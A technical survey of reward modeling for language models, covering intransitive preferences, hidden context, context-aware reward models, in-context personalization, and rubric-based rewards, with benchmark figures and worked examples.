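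HRC does seem to have an advantage here. Huang and colleagues used UltraFeedback ratings to build a dataset in which each prompt has one dominant response and three others that form a cycle. HRC and a two-plane GPM both learned the dominant response first, reaching about 75% accuracy, because they ranked the three pairs containing it correctly and got half of the three cycle pairs right by chance. They then learned the cycle. HRC learned the dominant response sooner and finished with higher accuracy, while a one-plane GPM failed to learn the cycle. The data match the pattern HRC was designed for, so the test favours it.

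On RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four responses, the differences were small.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM, one plane | GPM, two planes | HRC, reward + one plane | HRC, reward + two planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93 | 55.32 | 56.40 | 57.63 | 57.12 |
| Llama 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 69.69 | 70.95 | 70.67 |

GPM alone has no consistent lead over Bradley-Terry here. Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's results in the Ties category, where several answers are equally correct and the model shouldn't strongly favour one of them. With the 8B model, HRC scored 74.51% and the best alternative scored 73.53%. The reported percentages all match whole numbers of items out of 102, so this lead is a single item.

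HRC also doesn't fully separate ranking from cycles. The GPM part is purely cyclic only if its vectors average to zero. In a trained 2B model, their average was (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53 on a scale from 0 (the directions cancel out) to 1 (all the vectors are identical). Scoring a response against this average vector gives a number that depends only on the response, so it acts as another scalar reward. The GPM part therefore contains some of the ranking, and a developer can't use its size to measure how cyclic the preferences are.

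Huang and colleagues then trained policies on HRC with a schedule that gradually shifts weight from the ranking part to the cyclic part. In round t, the ranking part has weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part 1 − 1/√t. The weights go from 2 and 0 in the first round to 1.58 and 0.42 in the third and last, so the cyclic part never reaches equal weight. With the 2B preference model, the final length-controlled win rate was 44.75%, compared with 43.00% for equal weights and 40.08% for Bradley-Terry. With the 8B model, equal weights did about as well as Bradley-Terry (40.62% against 40.56%), and the schedule reached 41.90%. Reversing the schedule, so that the first round used only the cyclic part, lowered the result to 38.66%.

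These policies seem to benefit mainly from the ranking. The schedule also makes the ranking scores larger, which could help by itself. Huang and colleagues did not include a Bradley-Terry policy whose scores grew by the same factors, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the larger scores.

### How common cycles are

Both papers constructed their cycles from ratings, so their results don't establish how often people's preferences form cycles. Singh and Davidov cite several studies that report intransitive choices, from Tversky's in 1969 to one by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani in 2021, but add that researchers have disputed how common such choices are. Even if researchers agreed on a rate for choices in general, it might not apply to comparisons of long written answers.

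For a reward model, it also matters whether a cycle belongs to one person or comes from pooling several people's labels. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* gives two examples from UltraFeedback to argue that cycles can occur even when the criteria stay the same. In one, the prompt is a request for the history of an arts center in Mississippi. In the paper's account, response A is preferred to B because A is more accurate, some evaluators prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and others prefer C to A because C is more thorough. No single evaluator holds all three preferences. The ratings give little support to the cycle, since C scores higher than B on three of the four criteria and the totals rank C first, then A, then B.

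Pooling people's preferences doesn't often create cycles, even when their rankings are unrelated. Suppose three people each rank three responses at random. The majority preference is cyclic only if their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse of these three. That happens in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6% of the time. With a very large number of people, the rate is about 8.8%. The rate rises with the number of responses and falls when people share standards, as they usually do when one answer is plainly wrong. Cycles are most likely on prompts that serve several distinct purposes.

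One person's cycles are harder to detect. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with 70% probability. One label for each pair will form a cycle only 37% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who guesses at random. With 20 labels for each pair, the majority choices would reveal the true cycle about 86% of the time. But that takes 60 comparisons among the same three responses, and the person may start to remember earlier answers instead of comparing the texts again.

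A person may reliably reproduce a preference cycle because they switch criteria between pairs. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that one person can hold several conflicting utilities. Someone who judges the first pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness would produce the same kind of cycle as in the constructed datasets. Asking about each criterion separately would show whether this is happening.

The cause of a cycle affects what a policy should do about it. In the earlier example with three equally common purposes, GPO trains the policy towards giving each response a third of the time. Each user then gets their favourite answer a third of the time, and their least favourite just as often. A Bradley-Terry reward scores the three responses equally and leaves the starting model's proportions unchanged, so if those were already equal, modeling the cycle makes no difference. A reward model that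 takes the purpose as input can train the policy to give every user their favourite.

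## Giving the reward model a written context

When a prompt doesn't make its purpose clear, the simplest remedy is to write the purpose down and add it to the reward model's input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the judgment into two steps. First, someone states a context or a language model infers one. Then the reward model ranks the responses for that context.

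They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment basic if the person making it means it to apply in every conceivable circumstance, and non-basic otherwise. Few judgments about responses are basic. Even the preference for "Canberra" over "Sydney" as the capital of Australia reverses if the user wants wrong answers for a multiple-choice quiz. An annotator who picks the plain explanation of vaccines has assumed a particular kind of reader, and a reward model trained on that label learns the assumption along with the preference.

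In the second step, the developer adds the context z to the prompt as text and trains a standard reward model r((x, z), y) with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

### What the model learns when the context stays hidden

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input. It proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against all other responses. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly from a finite set of responses, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

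The reason is fairly simple. Where the loss is lowest, the win rate that the model predicts for each response, averaged over opponents, equals its actual average win rate. Predicted win rates rise with reward, so the response with the higher actual win rate must have the higher reward. (The theorem also includes a small regularization term, which doesn't change the order.)

Suppose 60% of the people who send a prompt have a purpose for which the responses rank A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% have a purpose for which the order is B, C, A. Then A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%, and the fitted model gives B the highest reward. If we remove C from the data, A gets the higher reward. Whether the reward model ranks A above B therefore depends on which other responses the developer collected.

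B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but to settle that we would need to know how much each response is worth for each purpose. A response's expected utility is its average utility across contexts, weighted by how common each context is. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference between expected utility and win rate with a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users get a benefit of 1 from an answer that leaves the grants out, the other 20% get a benefit of 10 from one that includes them, and all other benefits are zero. Including the grants has an expected utility of 2, against 0.8 for leaving them out. But the answer that includes them wins only 20% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry training gives the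 other answer a higher reward.

Expected utility averages the utility itself over contexts, while the Borda count averages the response's percentile rank among all the responses in each context. A response can't rank higher than first, however much the user needs it. This limits the influence of a few people with extreme preferences, but also that of a few people with urgent needs.

The two rules agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the utility of every response. They can disagree when the context matters much more for some responses than for others, as with the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the expected-utility ranking from comparisons alone. When each prompt has only one pair of responses, as is usual, the Borda count is the share of labels each response would win. Other responses can then affect the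 learned reward only through what the network generalizes from other prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

A developer who didn't record the context can still look for signs of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of utilities for each response instead of one score. They calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' average utilities. A low r² suggests that hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. With a normal distribution for each response, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. With a different kind of distribution, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Combining the labels lowered r² with both distributions, but a value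 such as 0.53 is hard to interpret without others to compare it with.

The distributions also allow a cautious reward, such as the first percentile of a response's utility instead of its average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled labels scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the better of the two cautious models. That cautious model was slightly less accurate on helpfulness, at 66.2% against 68.2%. Caution makes sense when one of the possible purposes is dangerous, but it doesn't help choose between a plain and a technical explanation of vaccines.

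### Two sources of error

Once contexts are explicit, a reward model can go wrong either by misjudging the responses within a context or by assuming the wrong context. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates these errors. Let Δ_z be the true reward of response 1 minus that of response 2 in context z, and let p(z) be the probability of that context given the prompt. Averaging over contexts, as expected utility does, gives the overall margin

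Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z

The model has its own estimates of the probabilities and margins, p̂(z) and Δ̂_z, which give an overall margin Δ̂. If we subtract Δ̂ from Δ, then add and subtract Σ p(z) Δ̂_z, we get

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z (p(z) − p̂(z))

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first term is the error in judging responses within each context. The second is the error in inferring the context, which has more weight in contexts where the model scores the responses very differently.

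For example, suppose someone asks which painkiller to buy. Of the people who ask this, 70% are otherwise healthy and 30% take a blood thinner. Response 1 is better by 1.0 for the first group and worse by 2.0 for the second, so it is slightly better on average, by 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.1. The reward model estimates the two margins fairly accurately, as 0.8 and −1.8, but treats the groups as equally common. Its overall margin is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.8 = −0.5, and it picks response 2.

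The error is 0.6, and the bound is 0.72. Misjudging the responses contributes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.20 to the bound, and misjudging the contexts contributes 0.8 × 0.2 + 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.52. The bound is higher than the actual error because the two mistakes about the margins partly cancel. Correcting only the probabilities would make the overall margin 0.56 − 0.54 = 0.02, barely enough to pick response 1, while correcting only the margins would leave it at −0.5.

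If the user mentions the blood thinner, the second term disappears. The true margin is then −2.0 and the model's is −1.8, so the model correctly picks response 2.

Making the context more specific tends to move error from the first term to the second. With no context, all the error lies in judging the responses. If the context were "the better response is A", judging would be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth. The bound doesn't show that adding context reduces the total error, because it holds for any way of dividing the possibilities into contexts.

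Calculating the overall margin also requires utilities from different contexts to be on a common scale, which pooled labels don't provide. If response 1 were worse by 4.0 for people on a blood thinner, response 2's expected utility would be higher by 0.5. But if each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, about 52% of the pooled labels (0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018) would still favour response 1. Doubling the harm hardly changes the labels because most people in that group were already choosing response 2.

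### Pairs that reverse with the context

The two-step method depends on reward models using the context they receive. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset, which the MiCRo paper later used to test its mixtures. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which response is better. A model that ignores the context therefore has an accuracy of about 50%.

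GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, starting from about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, it wrote two criteria and a response to suit each, then a short scenario for each criterion that implied it without stating it. It also checked its own examples and discarded those that failed, leaving 10,167 paired examples for training and 1,000 for testing.

One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The two criteria are whether the essay uses nutritional and historical facts and whether it considers the economic impact on the food industry. In the matching scenarios, one student is writing for a nutrition class and another is preparing for a business competition. Pitis and colleagues judged 100 pairs from each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with the labels on 97% of the criteria pairs and 95% of the scenario pairs.

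They then tuned a Mistral-based 7B reward model on about 34,000 comparisons, roughly 60% of them from the RPR training set. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each model ranked correctly.

| Model | No context | Criteria | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The same model after tuning | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
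| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

The untuned Mistral model scores 11.8 points lower when given scenarios instead of criteria, and GPT-4 Turbo scores 15.3 points lower. With a scenario, the model has to work out what someone such as a student in a nutrition class would want, instead of being told what to look for. Real users are more likely to describe their situation than to list criteria, so the scenario scores are probably the better guide to ordinary use. The tuned model's score drops by only 2.3 points, but it had been trained on scenarios from the same generator.

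The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo also favors the tuned model because of how responses were scored. GPT-4 Turbo rated each response separately from 1 to 10, and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random, which caused some of its errors. The data are also easy, since each response was written to satisfy one of the criteria. A 2B model tuned with the same method reached 96.8% on criteria and 90.9% on scenarios. Multifaceted Bench, which pairs responses written for different system prompts, is a harder test because its data come from another source. Tuning raised the Mistral model's score on this benchmark from 67.9% to 78.7%, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.0%.

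### Contexts that models ignore

A reward model could do well on RPR by matching the words of a criterion to the words of a response, so Pitis and colleagues also tried contexts with unusual instructions. In the "nonsense" context, the instructions are to give nonsensical responses and random ratings, so agreement with the original labels should fall to about 50%. In the "negative" context, they are to give examples of bad answers and rate worse responses higher. If a model normally agrees with 77% of the labels, reversing all its choices would lower that to 23%. These are the results on 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena.

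| Model | No context | Nonsense | Negative | Negative, if every verdict reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 77.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 | 22.4 |
| The same model after tuning | 77.2 | 53.5 | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 77.8 | 45.2 | 35.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 28.0 |

The untuned Mistral model still chose the better response nearly two-thirds of the time when instructed to choose the worse one. Tuning on RPR helped, but only enough to make the model's choices unrelated to quality. RPR contexts always favour one of two good answers, so a model trained on them is never trained to choose a bad one. The nonsense test is harder to interpret because a model that follows the request for nonsense should choose the worse response and score below 50%. This may be why Llama 3 Instruct scored only 28.9% on another dataset.

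These models are from 2024 and earlier, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest, but later work has found that the basic problem persists. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave reward models descriptions of a user's values and preferred style. Providing either raised accuracy by about 12% overall, but even with the full description the best result was about 75%. *EVALUESTEER* had filtered the pairs so that the right context was enough to identify every winner. Unlike an RPR criterion, a full description contains details that don't matter for a given pair, so the model also has to find the relevant ones.

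### Why a guessed context adds little

Most preference datasets don't record context, so Pitis and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to write one for each Chatbot Arena pair. It read the prompt and both responses, picked the better one, and wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same choice. With these criteria, the tuned Mistral model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. When they showed GPT-4 Turbo the user's choice before it wrote the criterion, accuracy rose to 90.9%.

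The first kind of criterion contains no new information about the user. GPT-4 Turbo saw the same text as the reward model, so the criterion could only reflect GPT-4 Turbo's judgment of the responses. When it scored responses directly, it agreed with users 72.0% of the time, less often than the tuned model. Models that started lower gained more from these criteria. The base version of Llama 3 70B rose from 60.6% to 69.0%, and GPT-4 Turbo rose from 72.0% to 77.1%, perhaps because it saw both responses together when writing the criterion but only one at a time when scoring. In terms of the bound, a guessed criterion can make the responses easier to judge, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what the user wanted.

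The 90.9% figure has the opposite problem. It overstates how much knowing the user's purpose would help, because a criterion written with knowledge of the winner can simply describe the winner, even when the vote was careless. In the memory study described earlier, the rates at which people repeated their own choices implied a ceiling of 80% to 85% for any reward model. If Arena users are about as consistent, no context written without seeing the vote could reach 90.9%. The figure does show that the tuned model can follow a specific criterion.

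Developers can sometimes do better than a guess because they know what an application is for. Pitis and colleagues wrote one context for each subset of RewardBench, such as a sentence asking for code without bugs, and the tuned model improved from 83.8% to 87.1%. This resembles a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. But in some subsets the sentence nearly gives away the answer. For example, the context for dangerous requests says that the response should refuse in a way that isn't dangerous. (Language models can also write whole lists of criteria for each prompt, called rubrics, which raise the same question of where the information comes from.)

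### Inferring the context from earlier choices

A user's earlier choices can be used to write the context. Pitis and colleagues tested this with five invented user profiles, each a paragraph describing someone's preferences. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the RPR test set as each user would. It then inferred a profile from 2 to 32 of the same user's labeled examples, and the tuned Mistral model used that profile as its context.

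| | No profile | 2 examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five profiles | 52.8 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 76.2 | 80.3 |
| Profile 3 (likes stories and metaphors) | 31.3 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| Profile 5 (practical and economical) | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 67.2 |

On average, two examples recovered 40% of the benefit of the true profile and 32 recovered 85%. Profile 3 gained most because the model's default preferences conflicted with it. However, these profiles were unusually easy to infer, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, labeled the data and then inferred them, using the same prompt for writing and inference. Real people are less consistent, and their preferences may not fit in a paragraph.

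Another option is to skip the written profile and give the reward model the examples themselves. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a model to do this with 1 to 16 examples. For each response it outputs a utility and a measure of evidence. The difference in utilities gives a win probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the evidence determines how sure the model is of that probability. A penalty pulls the model towards uncertainty, and it weakens as the number of examples N grows. For a single labeled pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the winner is

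(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, this is 67% after one example and 94% after 16. This target rises with the number of examples whether or not they are relevant to the pair, so 16 examples about poetry could make the model more confident about a tax question than they should.

Additional examples raised its accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners, from 60.5% to 70.8%. Hong and colleagues also reversed some of the labels in sets of examples about moral dilemmas. Their model's verdicts followed the share of reversed labels more closely than those of a language model acting as a judge. (In a related approach, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a person's examples to fit weights over a shared set of learned features.)

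Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that labeled examples are not enough when the new preferences differ from those seen in training. They study groups of people who share a reward function, but the same mathematics applies to a purpose that stays fixed across the examples. The reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ. A simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention predicts a new choice from the examples. In effect, it multiplies each example's difference in features by +1 or −1 according to the label, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear map learned in training.

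However, this average doesn't grow in proportion to θ. Suppose there is one feature and the responses always differ by 1 on it. With many examples, the average approaches tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.96 for θ = 4, so quadrupling the weight only about doubles the average. A linear map that is correct for θ = 1 would therefore estimate θ = 4 as about 2.1 and predict a probability of 89% instead of the true 98%. More examples would not correct this error. With several features, the distortion can be uneven and may also change which response the model prefers.

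Sun and colleagues' proof does not show that this is a fundamental limit of binary labels, although they present it as one. If the features vary enough, an ordinary logistic regression on the same examples would recover θ, because how often each option is chosen depends on how strong the preference is. The theorem applies to the linear layer, but a full transformer had similar trouble in their experiments. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters predicted 92.5% of simulated choices correctly for preferences like those in its training data, but only 69.4% for a new kind.

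Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In the model of decision-making they use, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce fast choices. If z is the label (+1 or −1) and t is the response time, then

difference in reward = ½ × (average z) / (average t)

For a difference of 4, the average label is 0.96 and the average time is 0.12, and combining these averages recovers the 4. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy on the new kind of preference rose to 87.5%, although its accuracy on familiar preferences fell slightly, to 90.5%. In real data from 42 people choosing between foods, accuracy on held-out people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples.

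None of these experiments involved responses from a language model. People can choose between two snacks in a moment, but they have to read two long answers to compare them. A developer would have to separate reading time from hesitation before the formula could be useful. The theory also averages times over several people with the same preferences.

A more immediate problem is that reward models may not use the labels in the examples at all. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, gave reward models pairs of responses that a user had previously compared, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. Of the predictions that were correct before the swap, only 14% changed. Swapped labels describe a user with the opposite tastes, so one would expect far more to change. Some should stay the same, because a user with the opposite taste in style may still prefer correct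 answers.

The models did make some use of the examples. On one dataset, including them raised a Llama model's accuracy on its training data from 49.6% to 99.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as the questions a user has asked before. If those questions are enough to identify a user from the training data, the model can recall that user's preferences without using the labels, which wouldn't work for a new user. Changing the wording of the instructions didn't help.

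Their alternative, P-TTT, uses the examples to make a small temporary change to the model's weights. Let kᵢ⁺ and kᵢ⁻ be internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses in example i, and let k represent a new response. In each layer that P-TTT modifies, the output for the new response changes by

η × v × Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺ · k − kᵢ⁻ · k)

where η sets the size of the change and v is a direction that the model has learned to associate with higher reward. A response that resembles the user's past choices more than the rejected alternatives moves in that direction. Swapping every label reverses the sign of the sum, so the labels now affect the calculation directly.

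P-TTT was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier methods. It needs only one pass through the examples, and the model doesn't reread them for each new response. But it stores the inferred context as a change to a weight matrix, which a user can't read or correct as they could a written profile.

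## Writing separate criteria for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, often with a weight for each. If a language model writes a new rubric for every prompt, both the criteria and their weights can change. For example, the rubric for a prompt that asks for a one-word answer can require exactly one word, whereas ArmoRM scores every response on the same 19 attributes. Users can also read a rubric and correct it.

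A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria a response meets. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the score as

R(x, y) = Σ wⱼ zⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the prompt asks for an email telling a customer that a delivery will be late.

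| Criterion | Weight | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new delivery date | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains the delay | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Apologizes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has fewer than 100 words | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Email A scores (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6 and Email B scores (2 + 1 + 2)/10 = 0.5. If we lower the weight of the delivery date from 5 to 3, A scores 4/8 = 0.5 and B scores 5/8 = 0.625, so the ranking reverses. Both emails apologize, so that criterion can't affect their order. A scores higher only if the date's weight is more than 4, the combined weight of the explanation and the word limit.

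*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) divides each response's score by the total weight of the prompt's rubric, so rewards for prompts with different rubrics are on the same scale. But this doesn't determine how much a better response to each prompt is worth.

A rubric also can't supply information its author doesn't have. If the prompt leaves out the user's purpose, a model writing the rubric from the prompt alone has to guess it, so the rubric has the same limits as the guessed contexts in the previous section.

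### Shared criteria, prompt-specific criteria, or both

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model, based on Qwen3, that combines a shared list of criteria with criteria written for each case. The model explains its judgment and gives the response a score.

Jian and colleagues train the model on ordinary comparisons. For each pair, the model scores both responses several times. A judgment of the chosen response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and a judgment of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the chosen response's average. For example, if the rejected response gets scores of 5 and 7, the average is 6, so a judgment that gives the chosen response 8 earns a reward, but one that gives it 5 doesn't. The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger one. When they used a constant reward of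 1.3 instead, the 8B model's performance collapsed late in training.

They also tested each kind of criterion separately on RewardBench.

| Criteria | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared only | 92.5 | 64.7 | 77.0 | 87.2 | 80.4 |
| Generated only | 88.6 | 70.4 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 81.2 |
| Both | 90.8 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 87.0 | 81.4 |

The 0.2-point lead for using both is too small to mean much on about 3,000 pairs, especially since each row shows the best result from any point in training. The differences by category are larger. Generated criteria helped on Chat Hard and Safety, while shared criteria helped on Chat and Reasoning. Accuracy with generated criteria alone declined as training went on, so the shared list may be useful mainly for stability.

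On RewardBench, the 8B PaTaRM model scored lower than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data (84.3 against 86.3). It scored much higher on RM-Bench (78.7 against 70.3), which varies the style of responses to test whether style misleads the reward model. The 14B models showed the same pattern. Jian and colleagues then used the 8B models to pick the best of eight responses. With responses from Qwen3-4B, PaTaRM's picks won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 14.7% for Bradley-Terry's picks and 14.2% for random ones. With responses from GPT-4o mini, both reward models' picks won 59.9%.

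These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of rubrics, because PaTaRM also generates written reasoning before it gives a score. A fairer control would be a model that does the same without a rubric.

PaTaRM also writes its rubric after reading the response, so it may judge two responses to the same prompt by different criteria. If it emphasized the delivery date for Email A and brevity for Email B, both could score highly, and comparing their scores would reveal little about which email is better. Writing one rubric from the prompt and using it for every response avoids this problem.

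### Learning criteria from preference pairs

A model asked to write a rubric from scratch may list generic virtues that both responses in a pair have. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for criteria that separate the two responses. A large language model first analyses each response on the relevant dimensions, quoting the text that supports each finding. It then turns the differences into a few rules, and *CDRRM* keeps them only if a judge that follows them picks the labeled winner. Liu and colleagues use 3,000 pairs to train a smaller model to write such rubrics from a prompt and two responses.

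In one of the paper's examples, the user wants an executive summary of a company's website. The better response is a short paragraph, and the other is a long, formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B preferred the report for its depth. With a generated rule that the summary must be complete, it chose the paragraph. Its average accuracy over three benchmarks was 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained without the contrast step, and 85.8% with the full method. Most of the contrast step's benefit came from RM-Bench, where it added 11.1 points.

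*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Auto-Rubric, a method that needs even less data. It takes one labeled pair at a time and has a language model propose criteria that explain why one response was preferred. If a judge using those criteria picks the wrong response, the model revises them, up to ten times. The method then selects a varied subset of the criteria from all the pairs. After 70 pairs, new criteria added almost nothing. The method grouped the remaining 60 or so criteria under five broad headings.

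Unlike the other two methods, Auto-Rubric ends up with the same list of criteria for every prompt. Any dependence on the prompt comes from the judge, which has to work out which criteria matter for a given request.

On RewardBench 2, Auto-Rubric's list raised Qwen3-8B from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model based on the same Qwen model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Auto-Rubric's result is impressive for a method that used only 70 pairs, although Qwen3-8B had already learned a great deal about good answers. Much of the gain may also come from having any explicit criteria. A hand-written judging prompt reached 78.9%, and Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method of extracting principles from preferences, reached 79.7%. Over four benchmarks, Auto-Rubric led Inverse Constitutional AI by only 0.15 points with Qwen3-8B, but by 2.7 points with Qwen3-32B.

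All three studies tested Qwen3-8B without their own method, and their baselines differ widely.

| Study | RewardBench, without → with the method | RM-Bench, without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| PaTaRM | 78.1 → 84.3 | 71.0 → 78.7 |
| CDRRM | 79.7 → 90.4 | 74.7 → 86.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | 92.9 → 93.5 | 86.9 → 88.3 |

On RM-Bench, Auto-Rubric's baseline is higher than CDRRM's final result. Differences in setup probably explain much of this gap. PaTaRM scores responses one at a time, CDRRM's judging prompt turns off Qwen's reasoning mode, and Auto-Rubric relies on votes over several judgments. Rubrics also added little to the strongest baseline on these two benchmarks, so a developer should let the judge reason before concluding that it needs a rubric.

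### Weights, overall scores and comparisons

*Rubrics as Rewards* describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. Jian and colleagues chose the implicit method for PaTaRM, citing evidence that it can work better. Its drawback is that a developer can't use the kind of calculation we did for the two emails to find out what changing a weight would do.

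The exact weights may matter less than the example suggests. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdict on each one fixed, and varied only how it combined the verdicts. Neither weighting the criteria nor arranging them in a hierarchy consistently improved on a flat list. With one judge, weighting added just 0.27 points. This makes sense because weights can change how two responses rank only when each meets some criterion that the other misses.

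Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad responses more sharply on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge gives the probability that a response meets each criterion. For the delivery date, it gives 0.9 when the response includes the date and 0.1 when it doesn't, but for a friendly tone, it gives 0.6 when the tone is friendly and 0.4 when it isn't. With equal weights, the date changes the total four times as much as the tone does.

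In a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easy ones. When the delivery date had a weight of 3, Email B won without giving the date. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies a remedy in which several criteria form a group and earn credit only if the response meets them all. Grouping the date with the explanation would leave A with 1/8 and B with 3/8, since each email meets only one of the two. B would still win, because grouping removes partial credit but doesn't make the date essential, as a gate on the date would.

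A judge can also use the rubric to compare two responses directly, which tends to be more accurate than scoring them separately. When Jian and colleagues gave PaTaRM both responses at once, without retraining it, its RewardBench accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.0% for the 8B model and from 87.2% to 89.7% for the 14B model. But ranking eight responses by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and reinforcement learning still needs a number for each response. Separate scores also show which criteria each response met, and they can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

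### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that a model that writes a critique before choosing between two responses can reach the right verdict with a bad argument, because there are only two possible verdicts. In one example, a judge model calls two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and prefers the better organized one. The human annotator preferred the same account, but because the other contained historical errors. Rewarding the model for its verdict would reinforce its mistake about the facts. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number.

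To measure how often this happens, the authors compared models' critiques with ones that people had written for the HelpSteer3 dataset. Critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7B reward model. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the person's main reasons closely enough, so these figures may include critiques that gave valid reasons the annotator left out. In the authors' check of the measure, it agreed with hand labels on 45 of 49 critiques.

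Their training method rewards the reasons as well as the verdict. A wrong verdict earns 0. A correct one earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the critique's main points match those in the human critique with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the model's points that match a human point and the share of the human's points that the model found. Suppose the human makes two points and the model makes three. If two match, the shares are 2/3 and 1, so F1 is 0.8 and the model earns the bonus. If only one matches, F1 is 0.4 and the model gets no bonus.

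Human critiques are scarce, and giving the bonus only on pairs that had them worked worse than giving no bonus. A second model, MetaRM, therefore learns to predict the bonus for the other pairs and is updated as the reward model's critiques change.

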